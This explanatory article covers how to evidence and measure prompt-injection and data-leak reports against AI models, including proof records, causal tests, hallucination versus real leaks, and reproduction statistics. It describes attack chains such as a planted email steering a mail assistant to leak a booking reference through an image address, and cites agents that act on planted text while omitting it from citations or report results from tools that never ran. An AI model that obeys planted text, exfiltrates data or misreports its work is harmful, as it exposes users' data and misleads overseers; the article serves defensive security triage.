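| A stranger's email reaches the mailbox | The original message, exported from the victim's mailbox | Its message ID and w5d8r1hn6yc0 | The tester pasted the text into the chat |
| The assistant reads that email | The result of the mailbox search in the application trace | The same message ID, under the conversation's ID | The assistant followed another email or a saved memory |
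| The assistant reads the hotel confirmation | The application trace | The confirmation's message ID and k7q2m9x4tb3z | The booking reference came from an earlier conversation |
| The model writes the image address | The streamed response | The response ID and both markers in one address | The victim asked for that address |
| The browser requests the image | The HAR file | The same full address, and the page that made the request | The tester opened the address by hand |
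| The server receives the request | The receiving server's log | The same full address, at a consistent time | A security scanner checked the answer |

The reporter can supply the first record and the last three, but the application trace has to come from the company that runs the assistant.

Until the company produces the trace, the markers give partial evidence of what the model received. If w5d8r1hn6yc0 existed only in the planted email, its appearance in the answer shows that at least that part of the email reached the model. Likewise, k7q2m9x4tb3z shows that the model received the booking reference. The report should describe these steps as inferred from the markers, because the reporter hasn't seen the mailbox search. A triager can then look for the trace instead of arguing about whether the reporter could have seen it.

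A matching time is the weakest link between records in the table, because a request at 9:05 could belong to either of two conversations the victim had open then. The full address ties the request to one answer if the tester used fresh markers for each run.

Even a complete set of bindings doesn't prove that the planted instructions caused the leak. The records would look the same if the assistant included web addresses from emails in its summaries anyway, or if it had a bug that added booking references to links.

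### Citing a text and acting on it

Some assistants cite documents as sources for their answers. If the mail assistant cites the planted email, that does not prove the email caused the leak, because the citation is part of the model's output and the model may have chosen it after writing the answer.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations, where the cited document supports the statement, from faithful ones, where the model relied on that document. They found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were not faithful.

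Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, they asked who played the Joker in a Batman film, and the model answered correctly and cited an article about the actor, Heath Ledger. They then copied four words of the answer into an unrelated passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the original article was still there.

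On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage 9% to 15% of the time. Larger commercial models may behave differently, so these rates don't transfer to a product such as Copilot, but they show that a few matching words can be enough to attract a citation.

The same study shows how a missing control run can mislead. In another version of the test, the researchers put the copied words into a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Without the copied words, the model cited the passage somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected passages it already cited. With them, it cited the passage 79% to 90% of the time, so on this measure the added words, if anything, made a citation less likely. Without the control run, the 79% to 90% rate would have looked like a strong effect in the other direction.

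An agent can also act after reading planted text without citing it. While producing their saved runs, Yun and colleagues recorded four cases in which an agent took an unauthorised action after receiving planted text. In all four, the agent's citations for that action omitted the planted record, though two agents had cited it earlier. A missing citation is therefore poor evidence that an attack failed.

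The assistant's own explanation of why it acted is not reliable evidence either, because a hijacked model can produce a false one. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares what the agent does with and without the influence of the outside text.

#### Testing for cause

He and colleagues define the effect of outside text on a tool call *c* as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of the call with the original text, and *p*₀(*c*) is its probability when the text still supplies facts but can't steer the agent. For example, if a call that sends out a booking reference occurs in 30% of runs with the original email and 1% of runs with a harmless version, the effect is the natural logarithm of 30, or about 3.4. A value near zero would mean that the email's instructions made little difference.

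Testers usually can't get these probabilities from commercial models, so they have to estimate them by counting runs. Reporting the counts themselves is clearer, especially if the call never occurs in the control runs, because the formula then has no finite value.

In a task with several steps, a new run may take a different path for reasons unrelated to the planted text. The agent might search the mailbox in a different order and never reach the hotel confirmation. He et al. deal with this by replaying the agent's earlier actions exactly and changing only the outside text before asking the model for its next action. Their system does this while the agent is running, as a defence, and blocks calls that don't reappear after the change. A vendor could use the same method to examine a report, since it can rebuild the model's context. An outside tester normally has to start each run from the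 beginning, so will need more runs.

Another approach is to remove one piece of text at a time and measure how the model's output changes, as *CausalArmor* (2026) does to detect injections. This works well if only one email contains the instructions. If two emails contain the same instructions, the leak may still occur when either one is removed, so both would look harmless. The tester would also have to remove both at the same time.

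Removing several pieces of text at once makes it hard to tell which one affected the agent. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested agents on 450 tasks that mixed trustworthy evidence with text that had no authority to decide the action. In 2.4% of comparisons, the agent acted correctly with all the evidence, went wrong when the researchers removed a piece of trustworthy evidence, and acted correctly again when they also removed all the unauthorised text. The unauthorised text as a whole seems to have mattered in those cases, but the researchers couldn't tell which part was responsible.

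That pattern could also lead a triager to miss a real attack if they add helpful information to the test mailbox that the reporter's mailbox lacked. In one of Liao and colleagues' examples, an agent has to email a contract to Alice, whose address is in a reliable directory entry. The entry can hide the influence of an untrusted note that names someone else. Without the entry, the agent may send the contract to the person named in the note.

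A removal test is informative only if the leak still happens when the run is repeated unchanged. Yun and colleagues tried removing the suspected text in the one earlier case that met their conditions. The unauthorised action didn't occur in the two runs without the text or in the two runs with it, so they couldn't tell whether the text had caused the original action.

Showing that the planted text caused the assistant to send data also doesn't quite prove injection. He and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file. Whoever can edit the file then decides what the agent does, but the user has told the agent to follow it. In the mail test, the victim asked only for a summary of the day's mail. The report needs the exact wording of that request to show that the victim hadn't authorized the assistant to send anything in response to the stranger's email.

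## Telling a real leak from invented output

Testing for cause can show that a planted email made the assistant send out a booking reference, but not that the reference belongs to a real booking. If the model made it up, the attacker has learned nothing about the victim.

Vendors' rules account for the possibility that a model invented its output. A 2024 version of OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts its bounty programme, puts hallucinations out of scope, including getting a model to "pretend to give you answers to secrets". Problems with a model's responses qualify only if they have a further security impact that OpenAI can verify directly. OpenAI (2025) also excludes hallucinations from the flaws it enters in the public vulnerability catalogue, and Microsoft doesn't pay for reports of code execution that the model made up.

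### How a model invents convincing data

A model can invent a patient record that is both detailed and consistent. Patient records have a familiar layout, with a name, a date of birth, an identification number and a diagnosis, and the model can fill in each field with something likely. The fields tend to fit together because each token depends on the text before it. After writing that a patient is 70, for example, the model will probably generate a diagnosis that suits that age.

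In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible programming requests, many of them involving software that doesn't exist. The models answered 54% of the requests with invented material and refused 31%. One request named a fictional package for loading settings from a file. The largest model replied with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip, and 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real. Another model attributed a different fictional package to Microsoft, which gave the reader a false reason to trust it.

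Models gave no warning for two-thirds of their inventions. They caught misspelled package names 86% of the time but wrote code for fictional, normal-looking names 94% of the time. For nonexistent packages and features, the rate of invention fell only from 88% in the smallest models to 61% in the largest. These rates apply to programming questions, so they don't predict how often an assistant will invent a patient, but they do show that supporting detail is poor evidence that something exists.

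Passwords and access keys are also easy to imitate because they have recognisable formats. A reporter shouldn't try a suspected password on a live system, since a real one would open someone else's account, but the account's owner can check it safely.

System prompts resemble one another, which makes them easy to invent. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected what appeared to be the system prompts of 41 commercial models and five parts of Anthropic's coding tool. Of these texts, 96% mentioned avoiding harm and 91% mentioned being helpful, so a model could write either instruction without having received it.

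#### Commands and tools that never ran

A model can also predict what a command would display without running it. *False Prophets* (2026) describes how the predicted output may show success where the real command would fail, because the model lacks information about the computer's network setup. The model may also shorten a long output or repeat a line the wrong number of times. But a prediction can be right, so correct output doesn't prove that the command ran.

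An agent's invented output may be partly the fault of the software around the model. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The share of runs in which agents reported results from tools that had never run ranged from 0% to 42.5%, depending on the model. No tool ran in 469 of the commercial models' runs. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool request and a final answer together, and the software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool.

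The rates depend heavily on Gurram's software, and the models were several generations old. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with that software but in 93.5% when it used its own built-in tool-call format.

People reading the agent's answers had trouble spotting invented results. Gurram compared the majority verdict of three human annotators with an automatic check of the tool records. The verdict and the check disagreed on 18 of 85 runs, and in eight of those the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. The annotators had only a description of each task to compare with the answer, so they couldn't know what the tool should have returned. A triager who receives only a chat transcript has the same difficulty.

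### Real details that didn't leak

A reporter may search for a name in the output and find a real person whose employer and email address match. The model is then less likely to have made everything up, but it may have learned the details in training or found them on the web. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) identifies birthdays, email addresses and home addresses as especially likely to come out of a model's training data.

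*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this output is real, using older open models whose training data included a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron. In runs of 5,000 prompts, one model produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 matched the Enron data. It also produced 939 phone numbers, of which 15 matched. Some of the others may have been real too, since the researchers checked only against Enron.

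Larger models produced a higher share of real addresses. Given only blank email headers, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, produced 4,963 addresses, of which 374 matched. Across all the tests, the models reproduced 27% of the addresses that occurred at least 50 times in the training data and 0.2% of those that occurred once. A detail that appears widely on the web is therefore weak evidence of a leak. A detail that a web search can't find is somewhat better evidence, but the model may have invented it.

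The conversation itself can also supply most of the answer. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured this by the overlap between the prompt and the private value:

c = L / n

where *L* is the length of the longest run of characters that appears in both, and *n* is the length of the private value. Suppose the prompt contains the fax number 5550142387 and the model correctly gives the phone number as 5550142388. The prompt already contained the first nine of the ten digits, so *c* is 0.9.

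In the largest model the researchers tested, overlap averaged 0.85 for phone numbers the model got right and 0.18 for those it got wrong. For email addresses, the averages were 0.90 and 0.50. When they looked only at cases with little overlap, correct answers almost disappeared. They conclude that earlier studies overestimated how much personal data models memorise. Makhlouf and colleagues used blank headers, which gave no such clues, and still obtained hundreds of real addresses, so some models do memorise personal data. However, a model may have worked out some of these addresses from the company's usual pattern of first and last names.

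A tester should keep the private value, and anything similar, out of the conversation. If someone types a colleague's name and employer and gets the right work address back, the match is weak evidence of a leak.

### The ChatGPT cross-user report

In August 2026 Bugcrowd published *URGENT*, a report by Adam Uzonyi, who runs a programming school. Uzonyi writes that he was using ChatGPT for an ordinary purpose when it produced detailed health information that came from neither his account nor his files. He leaves out the prompts and the data, partly to protect the person he believes the data describes, so outsiders can't test the claim.

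By Uzonyi's account, OpenAI's programme closed his first report as not reproducible. The reviewer said the report contained too little information to repeat the finding and asked for proof of impact. The programme treated a related report as a duplicate. Uzonyi then filed a third, with "critical data breach" and "prompt injection" in the title. The programme later reopened the closed report, saying that a broader internal review had validated an underlying technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". It rated the issue P1, Bugcrowd's highest priority, marked it as fixed and paid $2,000.

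Uzonyi acknowledges that "prompt injection" was the wrong label because nobody had injected any text. He now describes the problem as a failure to keep users' data apart. The label could have led a triager to look for planted instructions that didn't exist.

#### What OpenAI confirmed

Uzonyi concludes that ChatGPT exposed another user's health data, and his abstract states that OpenAI confirmed the data as authentic. But in the statement included in his report, OpenAI acknowledged only unexpected output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information" unrelated to his conversation. It did not confirm that the content was authentic, belonged to another user, or included personal or health information. Uzonyi presents no message from OpenAI that supports the abstract's claim.

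OpenAI confirmed a fault, but a fault can also cause a model to invent data. Uzonyi suggests two causes, both of which would have exposed real data. One is a mix-up in the cache, which stores the provider's calculations from earlier text for reuse. The other is a document search that failed to restrict results to the user's own files. He doesn't consider that ChatGPT might have lost his message or file and passed the model an empty or damaged input. The model could then have invented a medical record. That fault could also occur only in narrow conditions, and OpenAI could fix it and pay for the report even if no user's data had leaked.

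The P1 rating makes a real leak more likely, since an empty input alone would hardly deserve the highest priority. But the programme may have based the rating on what the fault could have exposed. Uzonyi's evidence makes a leak plausible but doesn't prove one. OpenAI's refusal to confirm a leak doesn't show that the data was invented.

Leaks between ChatGPT users have happened before. IAPP's *OpenAI bug exposed ChatGPT user data* (2023) reported that a bug may have revealed the payment information of 1.2% of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. The figure came from OpenAI, and an outsider could not have calculated it from a few screenshots.

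#### Whether specific data should trigger a check

Uzonyi argues that a vendor should check its internal records before closing a report that contains specific, consistent personal data. He thinks such detail should count in the reporter's favour because a model would rarely invent it coherently. Dasu and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that reasoning. If a model can invent a software package along with its options and maker, a diagnosis code is little reason to trust a patient record.

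A made-up calculation shows how little the detail may add. Suppose one in 1,000 reports of unexpected personal data is a real leak, and that specific, consistent details appear in 95% of the real leaks and 60% of the invented ones. The chance that a detailed report is real is then

0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.60) ≈ 0.0016

or about one in 630. If each check takes ten minutes, the vendor would spend about 105 hours for every real leak it found. That might still be worthwhile if the leak exposed medical records and affected many people.

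Detail also makes the check easier, because the vendor can search for a file name, record number or exact time. Uzonyi's recommendation is therefore sound, though his reason for it is weak. The triager's request for more information was also reasonable, but the failure to reproduce the output didn't show whether the original data was real, especially if the fault was rare.

The vendor should first check the text that the application gave the model in the reporter's conversation. If another user's record is there, and it came from neither the reporter's files nor the public web, the data leaked. If nothing like it is there, the model probably invented it or learned it in training. A cache mix-up would be an exception, because the model could process another user's text while the log of the reporter's conversation looked normal. In that case, the vendor would also have to search other conversations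 running at the same time.

Searching every user's files for the patient's name would be a poor first step because it would intrude on many people's privacy and might find someone else with the same name. Uzonyi assumes OpenAI compared the output with its internal records, but acknowledges that OpenAI hasn't said how it validated the issue.

### Ranking the tests

The tests below run from strongest to weakest as evidence that data in a model's output is real and came from the application:

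| Test | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Match to a planted marker | The model had access to a string it could not have guessed | The tester exposed the marker elsewhere, such as in the chat |
| Match to another record the tester controls | The output agrees with a private record whose contents the tester knows | The model could guess names, dates or common amounts |
| The provider's check of its own records | Where a stranger's data came from, even if nobody planned a test | The records may be incomplete, and outsiders usually can't inspect them |
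| An effect outside the model | A command, tool or request really ran | It may have carried invented data |
| Agreement across fresh sessions | The output was not a one-off | The model may repeat an invention or something it learned in training |

A planted marker is the strongest evidence because its randomness rules out a lucky guess. An ordinary record can still be good evidence if several unusual details match. A date of birth alone is much weaker, since an 80-year span contains only about 29,000 days.

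The order changes if the question is whether an action took place. A file created by a command is better evidence than a marker in the chat that the command ran.

Uzonyi couldn't use either of the top two tests on the original output, because he hadn't planned a test and the data wasn't his. Only OpenAI could trace that output. He could have tried to recreate the fault with two accounts of his own, by placing a marked file in one and using the other as he had before. If the marked content had appeared in the second account, it would have been strong evidence of the same kind of leak. Its absence would have shown little if the fault was rare.

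#### Why agreement between sessions is weak

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied factual errors that models repeat. For each question a model got wrong, they collected 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

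The researchers then tested a method that treats disagreement between answers as a sign of error. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The test used science and trivia questions, but an assistant could also repeat an invented password if that password is much more likely than any other answer.

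Asking a different model the same question can help distinguish a leak from invented output. Of the questions to which one model consistently gave the same wrong answer, a second model consistently gave that answer to only 9.6%. If a model with no access to the application produces the same "secret", the secret probably came from training or a common pattern. A different answer from the second model doesn't prove a leak, because models can invent different things.

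Zheng and colleagues also used agreement as their main test for extracted system prompts. They compared texts from repeated attempts and from different methods of asking, and accepted a result if the average similarity was at least 0.7. The results for all 41 models passed. In tests where the researchers knew the real prompt, agreement and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Their extracted text for xAI's Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI had published.

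This is reasonable evidence that the method often recovers real content, but it doesn't show that a particular extracted prompt is genuine. For models without a known prompt, the researchers acknowledge that their score measures "agreement across attempts rather than accuracy". They rated 68% of the extracted texts as weak because they contained little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines. Such texts would resemble one another even if the models had made them up. The researchers also used an API, where the customer normally supplies the system prompt, so some models may have had none to reveal.

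Getting different output in each session doesn't prove a leak either. The forum post *Security Flaw in OpenAI GPT-4.1 Exposes Other User Files (or hallucination)* describes a test in which the author uploaded a file and the model's first reply contained a different document. Each new conversation produced another unfamiliar document, which the author took as confirmation that the files belonged to other customers, but a model that invents a document each time would produce the same result.

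The author also noticed that later replies contained the file from the previous message. The first file may therefore have arrived too late for the model to read before its first reply. The author found the details convincing but admitted that they might be hallucinations. Planting a marker in a file on a second test account could have helped settle the question.

### Using a model's account of its own workings

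Models can be wrong even about who made them. Of the 41 models Zheng and colleagues tested, 11 named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one, even when the researchers asked in different ways. The researchers suspect the models had learned from other companies' models in training. A model's explanation of how a product works can also mix true and false statements, but it may still help a tester decide where to look.

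Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a successful use of this approach on Microsoft's consumer Copilot. The researchers asked whether a link could make Copilot run a prompt without the user pressing Enter. Copilot replied that it couldn't. When they kept asking why, Copilot named an undocumented parameter (a setting in the web address) and described protections that had supposedly disabled it.

The researchers built and opened a link with the parameter, and the prompt ran by itself. Without the parameter, a link only filled in the text box, and the user had to press Enter. Copilot's explanation was therefore right about the parameter but wrong about the protections. A triager could check which part was true by opening the two links, but not from a screenshot of the explanation.

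Varonis still needed separate evidence that data could leave. In its demonstration, Copilot read an email in a connected Gmail account and requested a URL on an outside server. Varonis prints an example request containing the encoded text of a test email, including a password that looks made up. A match between that text and the original email is much better evidence of a leak than anything Copilot wrote about its own design.

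Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. The post doesn't give the number of Copilot's other explanations that didn't lead to a flaw, so it can't show how reliable such explanations are as leads. A report that relies on one should describe the test that confirmed the flaw and mention the model's explanation only as the way the tester found it.

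## Measuring how often the attack reproduces

A planted marker on the receiving server proves that one leak happened, but it doesn't show whether the same email would work again or on how many recipients. Answering those questions requires a reproduction rate, which is the share of independent attempts, under stated conditions, that produce the full effect.

### What counts as an attempt and a success

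In the mail test, an attempt might begin when the victim asks for the day's summary and end ten minutes later. It succeeds if that run's private marker reaches the receiving server in that time. The tester should define an attempt and a success in writing before the first run, because they may later be tempted to drop a run in which the assistant crashed. The total should include every attempt that started, though the tester can list technical failures separately.

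The success rate can change several times over depending on which total the successes are divided by. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's reply and submit only the attempts they wanted judged. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The researchers used attempts, which is also the right choice for a bug report, because leaving out the runs that looked hopeless inflates the rate.

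A report should also define what counts as a success. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. In the tasks with planted instructions, an agent failed if it carried out some or all of the harmful action or if it refused the user's harmless request, so reading the failure rate as a leak rate would count refusals as leaks.

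Letting a language model decide whether an attempt succeeded adds more noise, which testers can avoid by checking for a marker in a server log. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, studied this noise in jailbreak tests, where a second model usually judges whether the reply is harmful. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The stricter figure isn't necessarily the true rate, since a single stray verdict disqualifies a reply. The gap disappeared when they turned off the judge's randomness, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. In the government tests, the judging models disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and language.

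The conditions to hold fixed include the wording of the planted email and the victim's request, the other messages in the mailbox, the account type, the settings and the product version. The markers have to change from run to run, but swapping one random string for another should rarely affect the result.

### Replays, fresh sessions and other people

An exact replay, which usually only the vendor can run, sends the model the same assembled context again. It measures how often the model produces the harmful output when the planted email and the private message are both in its context. It does not rerun the mailbox search that retrieved them.

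Repeating the test in fresh sessions gives the more useful figure for a bug report. For each run, the tester opens a new conversation, clears saved memories, plants new markers and asks for the summary again, so every step of the attack has to work again.

When another person repeats the test, they change conditions the reporter may not have thought to mention, such as the browser, the network or a feature the vendor switched on for only some users. If the reporter succeeds in 15 of 20 runs and the triager in none, chance probably doesn't explain the difference, and they should look for a condition that differs. Closing the report at that point can be a mistake. OpenAI's programme closed Uzonyi's first ChatGPT report as not reproducible, then reopened it and paid for it.

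Attacks that have worked before often fail when repeated. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks, partly on the models they had originally succeeded against. Many failed, although the success rate on the Claude and GPT models was at least 50%. Some decline was inevitable because an attack had to succeed only once to enter the collection, and even an attack that usually fails can do that.

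### Why temperature zero doesn't fix the output

Developers can often control how randomly a model picks its next token with a setting called temperature. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula for the probability of token *i* at temperature *T*:

P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where *zᵢ* is the model's score for that token and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one about 52% of the time. At 0.1 it does so 73% of the time, and at 0.01 almost always. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the highest score.

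This would make the output repeatable if the scores were the same each time, but on hosted services they vary slightly. Providers process many users' requests together, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a reply can change just because the provider grouped the request with different ones. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

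Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) shows where such differences arise by generating 1,000 responses to one prompt with the same random seed, a number meant to make the random choices repeatable, and arranging them as a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation, and nearly all the others split in two. Most splits probably change only the wording, but a split where an agent decides whether to open a web page could determine whether data leaks.

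Testers can't always control the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's API returns an error if a developer sets it for a reasoning model, while DeepSeek's accepts the value and ignores it. Ordinary chat products normally don't let users change it.

Temperature zero would be a poor setting for measuring a reproduction rate even if it made every run identical. Twenty identical answers amount to one observation, made under a setting that the product's users may never encounter. There is also little evidence that a lower temperature makes agents safer. In the government exercise, the Korean team ran its tests five times at each of 11 temperatures between 0 and 1 and found no significant difference in the agent's behaviour. It is better to run the attack repeatedly on the product's default settings and count how often it succeeds.

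### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires hijacking attacks to be "reproducible at least 50% of the time", but it doesn't specify the number of attempts or who must make them.

The main argument for such a rule is the cost of triage. If an attack works with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works 50% of the time, five attempts will all fail only 3% of the time, but if it works 8% of the time, they will all fail about 66% of the time. At 8%, a triager needs 36 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. If each attempt takes ten minutes, that is six hours of work on a report that may turn out to be wrong. Reliability also affects harm, because an attacker who has only one chance at a particular person gains much more from an attack that usually works.

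But many attackers have more than one chance. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) argues that a strict 50% requirement would exclude most real findings. In its example, an agent makes a million tool calls a day and an attack succeeds 8% of the time, which results in 80,000 unauthorised transfers a day. That figure implausibly assumes that planted text reaches the agent on every call. On a smaller scale, if an attacker sends the planted email to 10,000 users of the mail assistant and all of them ask for a summary, an 8% rate exposes about 800 mailboxes, and sending the emails costs almost nothing. Dziemian and colleagues also consider low rates a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day.

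The rule may also encourage reporters to keep improving an attack before they disclose it. That delays the fix and requires more testing of a live product.

So 50% is a reasonable bar for quick confirmation but a poor measure of danger. Instead of requiring 50%, a programme could ask for evidence that lets a triager check whatever rate the reporter claims. tianpan.co suggests a success rate over at least 20 attempts, the model version and configuration, and a log of at least one complete success. If a reporter claims 12 successes in 50, or 24%, and the triager gets none in 20, either the conditions differ or the claim is doubtful, because an attack with a true rate of 24% has only a 0.4% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

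### What a small count can establish

A reporter with five successes in five attempts hasn't shown that the attack always works. The lowest rate reasonably compatible with a perfect run of *n* attempts is the value of *p* that solves

pⁿ = 0.05

because at any lower rate, a perfect run would occur less than 5% of the time. This is the exact one-sided 95% lower bound. For five successes in five it is 55%, and for four in four it is 47%. Five is therefore the shortest perfect run whose lower bound exceeds 50%.

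For mixed results, Monteuuis and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which remains usable when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If *p̂* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Seven successes in ten attempts give Wilson limits of about 40% and 89%, so they don't establish a success rate of at least 50%. An attack with a true rate of exactly 50% would succeed seven or more times in ten about 17% of the time. The Wilson interval is an approximation, and the exact bound is safer for very short runs in which every attempt succeeds. After four successes in four attempts, Wilson's lower limit is already 51%.

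A strict statistical reading of the 50% rule would reject many honest reports. The table gives the fewest successes needed to put the exact lower confidence bound above 50%, and how often an attack with a true success rate of 70% would reach that number.

| Attempts | Successes needed | Chance that a 70% attack gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9 | 15% |
| 20 | 15 | 42% |
| 50 | 32 | 86% |

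With 20 attempts, an attack that comfortably meets the requirement would fail the test more than half the time. OpenAI doesn't mention a confidence level, and a triager could reasonably accept seven in ten. The confidence interval is more useful when the reporter and the triager get different results, because it shows whether chance could explain the difference.

### A 100% rate without a count

Radware wrote that the final version of ShadowLeak, its service-side attack on Deep Research, achieved a "100% success rate in repeated tests". Its post doesn't give the number of tests, so the claim could describe an attack that usually fails or one that rarely does. Three successes in three tests would put the lower bound on the success rate at 37%, ten in ten at 74%, and 50 in 50 at 94%.

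Radware also doesn't specify in the post what it counted as one test. Restrictions in the product sometimes blocked the agent's web request, and the planted email included an instruction to try again. If each request got through half the time and the agent made up to four per run, the same results could correctly be reported as a 50% success rate per request or about 94% per run.

OpenAI acknowledged and fixed the leak, so its existence is not in doubt. How often the attack reproduces affects how many victims an attacker could expect and how many clean runs would be needed to show that the fix worked.

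### Repeated attempts in government tests

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Agent hijacking is its term for indirect prompt injection. Staff ran attacks in AgentDojo against an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

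With one attempt each, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI staff made 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%. CAISI doesn't say how it counted successes, but it presumably counted an attack as successful if any of the 25 attempts worked. Success rates also varied widely between tasks. Stealing large amounts of data worked less often than sending a harmless email, though it would do far more damage.

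The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed is the main later work with official backing. The security company Gray Swan led the research, and CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute took part. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that participants beat every model at least once. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan kept repeating the competition through August 2026 and also set up a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agents. Such a bounty is closer to real bug reporting than the competition, which used partly simulated tools.

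The international exercise is less useful for measuring reproduction rates because its main results come from a single run for each combination of model and language, which Seah and colleagues list as a limitation. They also saw similar tasks produce inconsistent outcomes and suspected that the model's randomness was the cause.

Official guidance on statistics has concentrated on benchmarks rather than on triaging a single disputed email. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026.

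### When attempts aren't independent

The calculations so far assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next, which is easy to get wrong in a mail test. If the tester asks for a second summary in the same conversation, the model's earlier answer is still in the context, and the model may repeat the leak or refusal. A saved memory can carry the planted instructions into a new conversation. If the tester leaves old planted emails in the mailbox, the twentieth run has twenty of them and tests a much stronger attack than the first.

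An application may also store a finished summary and show it again, which using a new marker in each trial would reveal. It matters less if the provider caches calculations, because the model still chooses the tokens of each answer anew.

Survey statisticians have a formula for the information lost when observations come in groups. If a tester makes *n* attempts in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same group, the series is worth about

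n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. Twenty attempts spread over four conversations, with five in each and a correlation of 0.5, are worth fewer than seven. If every attempt in a conversation simply copies the first, they are worth four.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attack had a 4.7% chance of success on every attempt, the figures would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The most likely explanation for the lower actual rates is that some attacks worked fairly often and others almost never did. CAISI's results show the same pattern. At a constant rate of 57%, the chance of 25 failures in a row is less than one in a billion,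 yet a fifth of the attacks apparently failed every time.

A triager therefore can't use a published average to determine how many attempts a particular report needs. The reporter has to measure the rate for that attack in that product.

The order of the results can also suggest that the product changed during testing. Ten successes followed by ten failures give the same 50% success rate as a mixed series, but if nothing changed, all the successes would come first in only about one in 185,000 series with ten of each. The vendor probably changed the product halfway through, so 50% isn't the success rate of either version.

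### Finding an attack and then measuring it

Most researchers try many versions of a planted text before one works. Radware's first attempts failed, and later ones contacted the server only some of the time. This kind of search is fine, but the success rate in the runs used to choose a version overestimates how often that version works.

Suppose a tester writes 20 versions, each of which really works half the time, and tries each five times. The chance that at least one of them succeeds five times out of five is

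1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 47%

If the tester reports only that version, the results look to the triager like proof of a rate above 50%. The tester can avoid this by choosing a version, leaving it unchanged, and then running a new series that excludes all earlier runs.

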